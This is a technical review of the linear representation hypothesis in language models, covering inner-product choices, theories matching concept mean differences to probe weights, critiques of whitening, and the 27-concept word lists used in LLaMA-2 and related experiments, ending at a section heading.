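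This problem is less serious in the residual stream, where most researchers compare mean differences with probes. The change to queries and keys happens inside the head and doesn't affect the residual stream, so Yao and colleagues conclude that it doesn't rule out any claim about angles there. In Llama models, stretching one entry of the residual stream would change what the network computes, because each attention and feed-forward step starts by dividing the representation by its length, up to a constant. The stretch would change this length by a factor that differs from input to input, and no fixed matrix later in the network could correct for that. Rotations preserve length, so the neighboring weight matrices can compensate for them, but rotations also preserve cosines.

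The vector after the last normalization is an exception, because the normalization's gains allow a stretch like diag(1, 10). Researchers comparing directions at the final layer therefore need to report whether they took the representations before or after this normalization.

One could also object that training produces one particular set of parameters, and that its angles are facts about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues agree, but they want evidence that a result recurs across random seeds and training runs before anyone treats it as more than a fact about one run. Their argument doesn't invalidate residual-stream cosines in Llama models as measurements, but it also doesn't establish that the ordinary inner product is the one that reflects how the model uses its representations.

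### An inner product taken from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues had already proposed a different inner product for the final layer in 2023–24. They start with the unembedding vectors u and assume that all pairs of words that differ only in gender share a direction g, so u("queen") − u("king") and u("reine") − u("roi") are both positive multiples of g. The log ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is then a(h · g), where h is the final-layer hidden state and the positive number a depends on the word pair. Since g is the same for every pair, it acts as the weights of a probe for gender.

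"He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" give male and female words different probabilities, but switching between them should not change the odds for unrelated concepts. If the representations of all such text pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector v, then v is the concept's direction among representations. Concepts are unrelated in this sense, or "causally separable", if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot change from English to both.

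If a text pair changes the odds for gender but not for language, its direction v satisfies v · g > 0 and v · g_Z = 0, where g_Z is the unembedding direction for language. Adding t times v to a representation then raises the log ratio of "queen" to "king" by ta(v · g) and leaves the log ratio of "reine" to "queen" unchanged. This makes v a steering vector that changes gender without changing any concept separable from it.

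The two vectors need not be parallel. If g is (1, 0) and g_Z is (1, 1), then v must be a multiple of (1, −1), at 45 degrees to g. Adding g would make the output both more female and more French.

To connect the two, Park and colleagues look for a matrix M such that g · Mg_Z = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. They call this way of multiplying two vectors a causal inner product. Like v, Mg then has a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every separable concept. In D dimensions, the vectors that satisfy D − 1 independent zero-dot-product conditions all lie on one line. If there are enough separable concepts to provide these conditions, Mg and v lie on the same line, and their positive dot products with g mean that they point the same way.

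For the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2, this means 4,095 other concepts, far too many to collect. Park and colleagues estimate M from the vocabulary instead. They assume that learning that a randomly chosen word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, v · u and v_Z · u are uncorrelated when u is a random token's unembedding vector. If C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, this means v · Cv_Z = 0. Setting M = C⁻¹ satisfies both requirements at once, because with v = C⁻¹g the correlation condition becomes g · C⁻¹g_Z = 0, which is the definition of the causal inner product. Other matrices qualify too, and they write that they have no principle for choosing among them. Their choice gives

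v = C⁻¹g.

This conversion doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because it uses the covariance C of the unembedding vectors as well as the weights, and C changes with the coordinates. Suppose C is the identity matrix and g is (1, 1), so v is also (1, 1). After the stretch by diag(1, 10), g becomes (1, 0.1), and the unembedding vectors have variances of 1 and 0.01. Dividing each entry of the new g by its variance gives (1, 10), which is Av. Another option is whitening, which means choosing coordinates in which the unembedding vectors have the same variance in every direction. In those coordinates, g and v point in the same direction, and ordinary cosines equal those computed with the causal inner product.

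The theorems concern g, though, not the weights of a trained classifier. For Gaussian classes, multiplying unpenalized probe weights by the covariance of the representations gives the mean difference. In the corresponding step, Park and colleagues multiply by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. Their theorems don't guarantee that these two matrices map a concept's weights to the same direction, so a trained probe can differ from g even if every assumption about the word pairs holds.

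### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They chose 27 concepts, including ten kinds of change to a verb, male to female, country to capital and four language pairs. Every word had to be a single token. "Princess" was ruled out because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". This left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept, with 11 for gender. (Liu and colleagues later reused these word lists.)

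To test whether the pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the unembedding differences of the others, and projected the left-out difference onto that average. They did the same with the differences within 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs aligned clearly better for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

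They also compared the concepts with each other. Under the causal inner product, most were nearly perpendicular, but the verb concepts had larger inner products with each other, as did the language pairs. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product gave a similar picture in LLaMA-2, with some exceptions. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts under the ordinary inner product and much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary angles had little to do with meaning, but the causal inner product still worked. They suggest the ordinary inner product may fail there because Gemma uses the same vectors for input tokens and for unembedding.

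One experiment used the French-to-Spanish direction g, computed from 35 word pairs, as a probe on 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. Scores along this direction separated the two languages, but scores along the gender direction did not. This shows that a direction computed from word pairs can distinguish French from Spanish in running text. The experiment did not include training a classifier on these contexts, so it doesn't show whether a classifier would learn the same direction.

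The steering experiment used 15 texts after which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the". Adding the gender vector C⁻¹g raised the log ratio of "queen" to "king" but not that of "King" to "king". The capitalization vector raised the ratio of "King" to "king" but not that of "queen" to "king", and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither ratio. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer among the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word at 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen".

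The 15 texts provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would. At the final layer, adding t times v changes the log ratio by the same amount for every text, t times v · (u("queen") − u("king")). Measuring the log ratios therefore tests only a few dot products between v and differences of unembedding vectors.

Park and colleagues computed C⁻¹g from the vocabulary, so their results also can't show that it matches the differences between real texts. Texts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) starts from the representations instead. Nguyen and Leng fed LLaMA-2 the words from the same lists, each followed by a space, scaled the difference vectors to equal length and added them up. In the "king" test, the resulting gender and capitalization vectors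 moved the log ratios in the right directions, and the French-to-Spanish vector had little effect. So measured differences steer the model roughly as the theory predicts, but many vectors that aren't parallel to C⁻¹g could also pass this test.

### Would random vectors look the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the near-perpendicular concepts are an artifact of whitening. Much of their criticism concerns a follow-up paper in which Park and co-authors apply the same inner product to categories and hierarchies in Gemma-2B. They reran that paper's code on emotion words and found "joy" words nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They got the same geometry with five invented categories of unrelated words, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and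 "jelly", and again when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

One explanation for the small inner products between separable concepts is that whitening pushes token vectors apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the tokens meant. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in D dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically around 1/√D in size. We should therefore expect a small inner product between two separable concepts even without a theory that predicts it.

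The blocks of related concepts in LLaMA-2 do not fully answer this objection. Unrelated random vectors would not form blocks, but concepts built from lists that share words would, even if the word vectors were random. Suppose the whitened vectors of an English, a French and a German word, E, F and G, are perpendicular and equally long. Then F − E and G − F have a cosine of −0.5, only because both contain F. The verb concepts overlap in the same way, since "accept" appears in the pairs for both "accepts" and "accepted". Some of the block pattern could therefore arise even if the model had learned nothing about languages or verbs.

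The objection has a much harder time explaining the results of the test with left-out pairs. If the unembedding vectors were random, the average of ten gender pairs would not predict the eleventh unless the pairs shared words, and the 100,000 random pairs were whitened in the same way. The evidence that word pairs share directions therefore still holds, but the evidence that C⁻¹ is the right inner product is much weaker.

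A reader commented below the article by Golechha and colleagues that their plots show words on axes computed from those same words, so the nonsense categories could hardly have looked different. If that is right, these plots can't refute the theory, and the original plots of animal categories can't support it. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a reason to state the inner product explicitly, because the disagreement then becomes a precise question about which inner product makes concepts perpendicular.

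Later tests of whitening have had mixed results. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes networks trained to break each unembedding vector down into a small number of features, which had no coherent meaning without whitening. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening helps to carry concept directions over from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, while whitening with a fake matrix that had the same variances in random directions beat it in 51.0%. This suggests that the directions in C carried no useful information, at least for this task.

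Another finding by Acharya and colleagues bears more directly on the formula v = C⁻¹g. Using the 27 concepts from LLaMA-2, they found that mean differences between representations lie mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little, while in the four models they checked, unembedding differences lie mostly in directions where these vectors vary a lot. The formula predicts this kind of contrast, because multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance components and enlarges the others. The support is limited, because in 4 of the 17 models, including both Llama 3.2 models, the mean differences were no more concentrated in the low-variance directions than random vectors were.

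Their trained probes are harder to reconcile with the theory. The logistic regression weights lay in low-variance directions, like the mean differences and unlike g, which should be the ideal probe. This may have little to do with the models, since a penalized probe trained on 4 to 228 word pairs per concept in up to 5,120 dimensions tends to end up close to the mean difference by construction.

### One inner product or many

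The choice of inner product can matter more when the unembedding vectors vary more unevenly across directions. If they vary equally in all directions, C⁻¹g is parallel to g. Otherwise the bound from the previous section applies, where k is now their largest variance divided by their smallest. For k = 2, the cosine between g and C⁻¹g is at least 0.94, but for k = 100 it can be as low as 0.20. Nguyen and Leng examined the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2 and found that most of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these variances, fall in a narrow range. That would explain why ordinary angles worked well in LLaMA-2. They also computed nearly identical concept directions with and without whitening, but this is weaker evidence because whitening in their method only changes the weight of each difference vector in the sum.

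In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) have since abandoned the idea of one fixed inner product. They include all three researchers who proposed the original theory, and they now criticize its steering experiments because the log ratio of "King" to "king" can stay constant while probability shifts to entirely different words. They also call adding probe weights to a representation a "type mismatch", because the two follow different transformation laws.

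They replace C with C(h), the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each token counts in proportion to the probability that the model gives it after the current text. The old C is the special case in which all tokens are equally likely. To steer with probe weights w, they take a small step Δh that solves

C(h)Δh = εw,

where ε sets the size of the step, then recompute C(h) and repeat. They call this dual steering. They prove that the representation closest to the original one among all those with a given probe score lies on such a path, where "closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C(h), because when the model considers only a few tokens likely, the covariance is close to zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution.

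On Gemma-3-4B, dual steering and simple addition both made the target words more likely for concepts such as English to French and the change from a verb's base form to its third person. When a text about what it costs US taxpayers ended in "to build and", simple addition also gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from words such as "maintain" to "maintains". Across the concepts tested, dual steering better preserved the rest of the distribution.

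If the conversion depends on C(h), the same probe weights correspond to different changes in the representation after different texts. At the final layer, the angle between a probe and its matching difference vector would then vary with the text. Park, Nief and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work, although most steering takes place there. They did find that simply adding the mean difference between representations often worked well. For several concepts, it shifted probability from one word in each pair to the other while keeping the pairs' total probability steady. This would be expected from the transformation laws, since a mean difference is already a change in the representation and needs no conversion.

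## What theories of next-token prediction say the match should be

The transformation laws show when the cosine between a difference vector and a probe is meaningful, but not what value to expect. A theory of what language models learn could predict that value. Liu and colleagues start from the training objective, next-token prediction, and derive an equation that links concept directions to probe weights. The equation fixes only a dot product, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the two directions coincide, and its proof has gaps.

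### Text generated from hidden concepts

The theory assumes that a text x and its next token y both come from a combination c of hidden concepts, such as "female, English, past tense". Each concept has a finite number of values, and concepts can depend on each other in any way. The combination determines how likely every text and every next token is, and the text affects the next token only through c. Therefore

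P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x), where the sum runs over all combinations.

P(c | x) is the probability of the combination c given the text x. Earlier theories of this kind often required that a reader be able to recover c without error. Liu and colleagues allow some error and measure it by ε, the probability that the most likely combination given both the text and the next token is wrong.

They also assume that training has succeeded, so that the model's softmax gives the true P(y | x). Bayes' rule gives another expression for the same probability, which holds for every combination c:

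log P(y | x) = log P(c | x) + log P(y | c) − log P(c | x, y).

The left side does not depend on c, so one can average the right side over combinations with any weights. The proof uses P(c | y), the probability of each combination given the token alone. Subtracting the result for a reference token y₀ removes the softmax denominator and leaves

h · (u(y) − u(y₀)) = Σ [P(c | y) − P(c | y₀)] log P(c | x) + constant − r(x, y).

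The constant depends on the tokens but not on the text, and r collects the terms with log P(c | x, y). Each token y gives one such equation. With D dimensions, D tokens are enough to solve for h, provided that no difference u(y) − u(y₀) is a weighted sum of the others. This is the diversity condition, and it is mild, since randomly initialized vectors almost never satisfy such an exact relation. The solution is

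h(x) = Aℓ(x) + b − remainder,

where ℓ(x) lists log P(c | x) for every combination, b is a constant vector and A is a fixed matrix with one column per combination. (This A has nothing to do with the coordinate changes of the previous section.) If the remainder is negligible, the final representation is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text.

Two further conditions are meant to make the remainder negligible. One concerns the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between P(c | y) and P(c | y₀) has to shrink faster than 1/|log ε| as ε approaches 0. The coverage condition says that replacing y₀ with y as the next token changes log P(c | x, y) by at most δ for any combination. Together they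 limit the remainder in each equation to roughly

2 × (total variation distance) × |log ε| + δ,

and the theorem lets both ε and δ go to 0.

### Difference vectors and probes under the theory

Suppose that two texts x₁ and x₀ differ only in gender and that each leaves little doubt about its concepts. P(c | x) is then close to the probability of the gender times the probability of everything else. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the part for everything else is supposed to cancel when one subtracts the two representations. This leaves

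h(x₁) − h(x₀) ≈ Ã[log P(gender | x₁) − log P(gender | x₀)].

The matrix Ã has one column for each gender, which is the sum of all the columns of A whose combinations include that gender.

With only two values, the result can be simplified further than Liu and colleagues take it. The coefficients P(c | y) − P(c | y₀) add up to zero over all combinations, because each distribution adds up to 1. The columns of A therefore add up to the zero vector, and the two columns of Ã must be exact opposites, −a for male and a for female. Gender then contributes

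a × log [P(female | x) / P(male | x)]

to the representation. Every difference vector for gender is a multiple of a, and so is their average. (The paper reaches the same direction by assuming that female texts rule out "male" about as firmly as male texts rule out "female". The cancellation makes this assumption unnecessary.)

The score of a logistic regression probe is its estimate of the log odds. If a text's log odds for female rise by 1, its representation moves by a, so an ideal probe has to satisfy

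w · a = 1.

For a concept with several values, the paper writes this as WÃ ≈ I, where W has one row of weights per value and I is the identity matrix. Since the columns of Ã add up to zero, the equation can hold only after adding a constant to each column of the product. These constants don't change the softmax output.

The other concepts may not fully cancel, because logarithms magnify changes in small probabilities. If the probability of French is 0.1% given one text in a pair and 0.3% given the other, the probabilities differ by only 0.002, but their logarithms differ by 1.1. The proof treats this contribution as negligible because the difference between the probabilities goes to zero. Two texts that seem to a human reader to differ only in the intended concept could therefore still differ along the direction for French.

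### From a dot product to a cosine

Even if w · a = 1 holds exactly, the angle between the two vectors can be anything below 90 degrees, because any w with a positive w · a can be rescaled to make the product 1. The cosine of the angle is 1/(‖w‖‖a‖), which equals 1 only for the shortest weight vector that satisfies the equation. Whether a probe can use that vector depends on the other concepts it has to ignore.

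Two concepts could have the unit-length directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A probe whose output changes with the first concept but not the second must satisfy w₁ · a₁ = 1 and w₁ · a₂ = 0, so w₁ = (1, −0.75). The corresponding probe for the second concept is w₂ = (0, 1.25). The dot products between directions and probes form the identity matrix, as the theory requires. But both probes have length 1.25, so each has a cosine of only 0.8 with its own concept's direction, an angle of about 37 degrees.

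In their tests on language models, Liu and colleagues scale both sets of vectors to length one and still expect the identity matrix. After scaling, the example gives 0.8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If the diagonal is 1, each probe is parallel to its own concept's direction, so a zero between one concept's probe and another concept's direction means the two directions are perpendicular. The scaled matrix can therefore equal the identity only if all the concept directions are perpendicular, which the corollary does not establish. Separable concepts are perpendicular by definition under the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues' tests use ordinary cosines.

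Nearly perpendicular pairs are not always enough either. If a probe has to ignore many other concepts exactly, the shortest weight vector that works is the part of a perpendicular to all the other directions, scaled up. For m randomly chosen directions in D dimensions, its cosine with a is about

√(1 − (m − 1)/D).

With 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the predicted cosine between a concept's direction a and its probe's weights is 0.997. With 3,000 concepts it falls to 0.52 because many small overlaps add up, even though almost any two concept directions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A strongly penalized probe would leave in some interference and stay closer to a, and a probe trained on a short word list only has to cancel out whatever varies within that list. The theory therefore doesn't predict a single cosine for each concept, since the value also depends on the training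 data.

Once there are more concepts than dimensions, no set of probes can read all of them exactly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study this case. They give every feature i two vectors. The representation vector aᵢ is what the feature adds to the model's state, and the probe vector bᵢ reads the feature back. If feature j has value zⱼ, the representation is Σ zⱼaⱼ and the probe returns

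bᵢ · h = Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ).

The probe works if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the other products are small enough that the total interference from the active features stays small. This does not require aᵢ and bᵢ to be parallel, or the representation vectors of different features to be perpendicular.

Garg and colleagues show with a construction how far apart the two vectors can be. They take many nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ and two more, p and q, that are nearly perpendicular to those and to each other, and set

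aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

The dot product bᵢ · aᵢ is still about 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ about 0, so every probe measures its own feature. But at λ = 3 the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is only about 0.1, while the cosine between any two features' representation vectors is about 0.9, as is the cosine between their probe vectors. A researcher who looked only at the unscaled dot products, which form almost a perfect identity matrix, would miss this.

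The component λq does nothing useful in this construction, and a penalty on the weights would tend to remove it. The probe still works with bᵢ = cᵢ, and its cosine with aᵢ rises to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The cosine goes no higher because all the representation vectors share p, and a probe that also used p would react to every active feature.

Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out such cases. Garg and colleagues prove that if neither vector is longer than γ and the probe's error stays below a tolerance ε (unrelated to the ε in the previous theory), the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². At a tolerance of 0.1, this minimum is 0.9 for γ = 1 but only 0.225 for γ = 2. Even with γ = 1, the representation vectors of different features must be perpendicular only as the tolerance goes to 0. At a tolerance of 0.1, the bound still allows a cosine of about 0.55 between them. The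 vectors must meet the length limit while the probe gives correct values, so scaling them to length one after training, as in the tests on language models, does not satisfy this requirement.

A model needs more dimensions to make features readable by linear probes than to only represent them along directions. If at most k of m features are active at once, roughly k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to represent them along directions and recover them with a nonlinear method. Garg and colleagues prove that with linear probes, the required number of dimensions grows almost as fast as k². Linear readability is therefore a stronger requirement than linear representation, although papers on the linear representation hypothesis often treat the two as one claim.

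### How strong the conditions are

All of this took the linear formula for h as given. The coverage condition, which the proof needs, is much more restrictive than its description as a mild regularity assumption suggests. By Bayes' rule,

log P(c | x, y) − log P(c | x, y₀) = log [P(y | c) / P(y₀ | c)] − h · (u(y) − u(y₀)).

The first term on the right does not depend on the text. If the left side never exceeds δ in absolute value, then h · (u(y) − u(y₀)) lies within δ of the same number for every text, so its values for any two texts differ by at most 2δ. As δ goes to 0, the D dot products become the same for all texts. Under the diversity condition, these dot products determine h, so the representations also become the same.

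Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the combinations relevant to a given text, which would be weaker, but their proof applies it to every combination that y₀ could express. For any fixed δ, the bound allows the remainder to change between two texts by as much as the dot product does. The linear formula might still be accurate in real models, but the proof doesn't show that the linear part is larger than the remainder, and a difference vector's direction depends on which is larger.

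Suppose "queen" is 50 times as likely as "king" when the hidden gender is female and one-fiftieth as likely when it is male. If a text gives "female" a probability of 90%, the log odds of "female" are 2.2 and the model's log ratio of "queen" to "king" is close to that, at 2.0. At 99.9%, the log odds are 6.9 but the log ratio is only 3.9, because no text can make "queen" more than 50 times as likely as "king". The representation therefore follows the log odds while the text leaves some doubt about gender, then levels off. Yet the corollaries about difference vectors and probes assume that the text leaves almost no doubt. For such clear texts, pairs share a gender direction only if gender changes the log ratio of any two tokens by about the same amount, whatever the other concepts are.

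The formula holds exactly in one case, when each token alone determines the whole combination. If "queen" can only come from one combination, the average over P(c | y) has a single term, log P(c | x, y) is log 1, and the remainder is zero. The total variation distance between tokens that express different combinations is then 1, the opposite of what the theorem assumes. The paper also claims an exact result whenever text and token together determine c. But if the token alone is consistent with several combinations, the average includes logarithms of zero, and the argument fails.

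### What the checks measured

Liu and colleagues could not observe the hidden concepts behind real text, so they checked their conditions with proxies. They trained probes for 27 concepts, divided the 27 output probabilities for each input by their sum, and treated the results as a probability distribution over concepts. Their proxy for ε is 1 minus the largest of these normalized probabilities. Its 5% quantile was 0.7473, so only the most confident 5% of inputs had values below that.

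They multiplied |log 0.7473|, which is 0.29, by an estimated total variation distance for each concept. The distances ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, apart from the reference concept's zero, so no product exceeded 0.09. They concluded that the remainder is negligible. But |log ε| is small here because the measured uncertainty is large, and complete uncertainty (ε = 1) would make every product zero. The theorem concerns values of ε near 0. At ε = 0.01, the largest distance would give a product of 1.35.

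The bound doesn't apply at 0.75 in any case. Its derivation assumes that the most likely combination has a probability near 1 and that |log ε| is about the size of the other logarithms in the sum. With 0.7473 standing in for ε, |log ε| is only 0.29. The largest share is about 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.4. The other 26 shares average 0.029, which has a logarithm of −3.5. Both logarithms are several times larger in magnitude than |log ε|. The check also leaves out δ.

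A value of 0.75 also doesn't show that the model is unsure about the concepts, because concepts are not mutually exclusive. A word can be feminine, plural and French at once. If four probes gave a probability of 1 and the other 23 gave 0, each of the four would get a share of one quarter, and the stand-in would be exactly 0.75 with no uncertainty. The numbers can show how concentrated the rescaled probe outputs are and how much they change between word lists. The stand-in does not estimate the theorem's ε, which is about complete combinations of all concepts, given both the text and the next token.

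A second check used probe accuracy, on the reasoning that a large remainder would make concepts hard to classify. Most of the 27 probes did well on held-out words, though the results for pronouns and their possessives were unstable, with only four pairs. But high accuracy is compatible with a large departure from the linear formula, because it only requires most examples to fall on the right side of a boundary. In the "queen" example, the log ratio levels off at 3.9 without making male and female texts any harder to tell apart.

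In simulations, the concepts are known. In the first one, three binary concepts generated up to 24 binary variables, and a small network learned to predict one hidden variable from the others. Logistic regression on the network's features recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of visible variables grew, as the theory predicts when text contains more information about its concepts. Results were similar with four to eight concepts and several random patterns of dependence between them. Liu and colleagues report only classification accuracy. They did not compute log P(c | x) exactly to test the formula itself, or compare mean differences with probe weights, though a simulation allows both. The first simulation also may not meet the diversity condition. If the network's features have 256 entries, like its layers, the condition requires 257 outcomes, and 24 binary variables have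 at most 48.

### Other theories of the same match

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that makes the linear formula exact. In its model, all concepts are binary and each token reveals the value of every concept. A text can leave some concepts open: "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The paper defines a concept as having a "matched representation" if the differences between unembedding vectors and the differences between text representations all point along one common direction. Because the unembedding difference acts as a classifier for the next word, this comes close to a match between mean difference and probe, although the definition does not involve a probe trained on labelled examples.

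The first theorem concerns the unembedding vectors, u. Suppose the log odds of gender are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as happens when concepts are independent. Then u("queen") − u("king") and u("woman") − u("man") have the same dot product with the representation of each such context. The two differences must therefore be identical within the space those representations span, but they may differ outside it.

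Jiang and colleagues use gradient descent to account for the rest of the space. In their model, when a text settles gender, words of the other gender have a probability of zero. A softmax can approach but never reach zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, just as unpenalized logistic regression does with separable classes. They isolate this part of training, hold the text representations fixed, and prove that the unembedding differences for all word pairs turn towards the same direction, the one with the widest margin.

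Let h₁ and h₀ be the representations of two contexts that settle a concept in opposite ways. The widest-margin direction is the shortest v with v · h₁ ≥ 1 and v · h₀ ≤ −1. If h₁ and h₀ are equally long, v is parallel to h₁ − h₀, so the match is exact and the cosine is 1. With unequal lengths, such as h₁ = (2, 0) and h₀ = (0, −1), v is (0.5, 1) and h₁ − h₀ is (2, 1), so the cosine is 0.8. Llama's last normalization makes all representations equally long, up to its gains, so this simplified case would favor a match there. But real training changes both sets of vectors at once, over far more than two contexts.

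Jiang and colleagues also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product. This result would provide the missing justification for inferring a cosine of 1 from w · a = 1.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the first theory. It writes the representation as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. For 27 binary concepts, the earlier formula needs one column for each of 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million, while the new one needs 54. To get the smaller formula, Liu, Gao and colleagues assume that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept, which would exclude the kingdom example of Jiang and colleagues. The levelling-off at clear texts is a problem for this version too.

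Without labels, the mixture does not determine the concept directions. The representation (1.6, 0.8) could be one unit each of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), or 1.6 units of (1, 0) and 0.8 of (0, 1). *Concept Component Analysis* narrows the choice by assuming only a few concepts are active in any text. It learns one matrix that computes concept values from the representation and another that reconstructs the representation from those values, so each concept again has two vectors that need not be parallel.

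The researchers evaluated the method against supervised probes for the same 27 concepts, on models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. The best variant's features had an average correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with the probes' estimates, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders, a common method for finding features without labels. These correlations compare scores rather than directions, and two weight vectors that differ only along a direction in which the tested words don't vary give identical scores, whatever the angle between them. Because the probes serve as the reference, the test also cannot show whether the probes agree with the mean difference.

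Some features of a representation follow from a model's predictions alone. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that if two models give identical next-token probabilities, an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the predictions, even if one model uses more dimensions. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties therefore hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. One such property is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Another is that a flat boundary separates the texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no".

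An invertible map can change the cosine between a difference vector and a probe without changing the next-token probabilities or the equation w · a = 1. A theory based only on those probabilities can therefore derive the equation but not the cosine. To predict the cosine, it must also include an account of which model training produces among those with the same probabilities.

Marconato and colleagues also do not assume the diversity condition, which allows another mismatch. If representations have three dimensions but the unembedding differences lie in the plane of the first two, the third entry of a representation never affects a prediction. A mean difference of (1, 0, 3) would then lie mostly along a direction that has no effect on the output, and a probe could rely on that direction too. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so its unembedding vectors probably leave few such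 directions, if any.

The theorems derived from next-token prediction all use the softmax formula, so they apply only to the final layer. Garg and colleagues discuss intermediate layers, but they assume linear representation there rather than deriving it from training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and note that linear structure often appears in intermediate layers and can weaken or change before the output. A cosine measured in layer 15, whether near 1 or near 0, would therefore neither support nor contradict their theorem.

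## The test on 27 word concepts in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models

In work presented as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their theory that the mean difference for a concept should point the same way as the probe for that concept. They computed a mean difference and trained a probe for each of 27 lists of word pairs, then compared every mean difference with every probe. They report that the directions matched as predicted in existing language models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. With so few words per concept, the two directions could agree closely even if a model had learned nothing about the concepts, so how much the result shows depends heavily on the controls.

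### The word lists

The lists come from Park and colleagues, who compiled them for their LLaMA-2 experiments. They took 18 lists from the Bigger Analogy Test Set and the capitals from a public file. ChatGPT-4 generated the other eight, including all the translations. Each list stands for one binary concept. (Liu and colleagues call a whole list a "counterfactual pair", so their 27 counterfactual pairs contain 2,024 word pairs.)

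| Concept | Example | All pairs | Single-token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb → third person | accept, accepts | 50 | 32 |
| verb → -ing | add, adding | 50 | 31 |
| verb → past | accept, accepted | 50 | 47 |
| -ing → third person | adding, adds | 50 | 27 |
| -ing → past | adding, added | 50 | 34 |
| third person → past | adds, added | 50 | 29 |
| verb → -able | accept, acceptable | 50 | 6 |
| verb → -er | begin, beginner | 50 | 14 |
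| verb → -tion | compile, compilation | 50 | 8 |
| verb → -ment | agree, agreement | 50 | 11 |
| adjective → un- | able, unable | 50 | 5 |
| adjective → -ly | according, accordingly | 50 | 18 |
| small → big | brief, long | 25 | 20 |
| thing → color | ant, black | 50 | 21 |
| thing → part | bus, seats | 50 | 13 |
| country → capital | Austria, Vienna | 158 | 15 |
| pronoun → possessive | he, his | 4 | 4 |
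| male → female | actor, actress | 52 | 11 |
| lowercase → capitalized | always, Always | 73 | 34 |
| singular → plural | album, albums | 100 | 63 |
| adjective → comparative | bad, worse | 87 | 19 |
| adjective → superlative | bad, worst | 87 | 9 |
| frequent → infrequent | bad, terrible | 86 | 32 |
| English → French | April, avril | 116 | 46 |
| French → German | ami, Freund | 128 | 35 |
| French → Spanish | année, año | 180 | 35 |
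| German → Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | 228 | 22 |

The last column counts the 641 pairs that Park and colleagues used after dropping every word that LLaMA-2 splits into several tokens. The column before it gives the counts from Liu and colleagues, who apparently kept such words.

This could matter a lot for words with suffixes. Suppose a tokenizer splits "enjoyable" into "enjoy" and "able", and a researcher uses the representation at the last token. The difference vectors for all words split this way would share a direction because each runs from a verb to the same final token, "able", even if the model had no concept of something being possible. In LLaMA-2, only 6 of the 50 pairs in the "-able" list may have avoided this problem.

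Some pairs also differ in more than the intended concept. "Ami" and "Freund" both mean "friend", but the German word starts with a capital letter, as all German nouns do. Park and colleagues found that their capitalization direction overlapped with every language direction except French to Spanish, and suggested that this was because spelling rules differ between languages. A mean difference and a probe for French and German could therefore agree perfectly even if both partly represent capitalization.

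### From words to an alignment matrix

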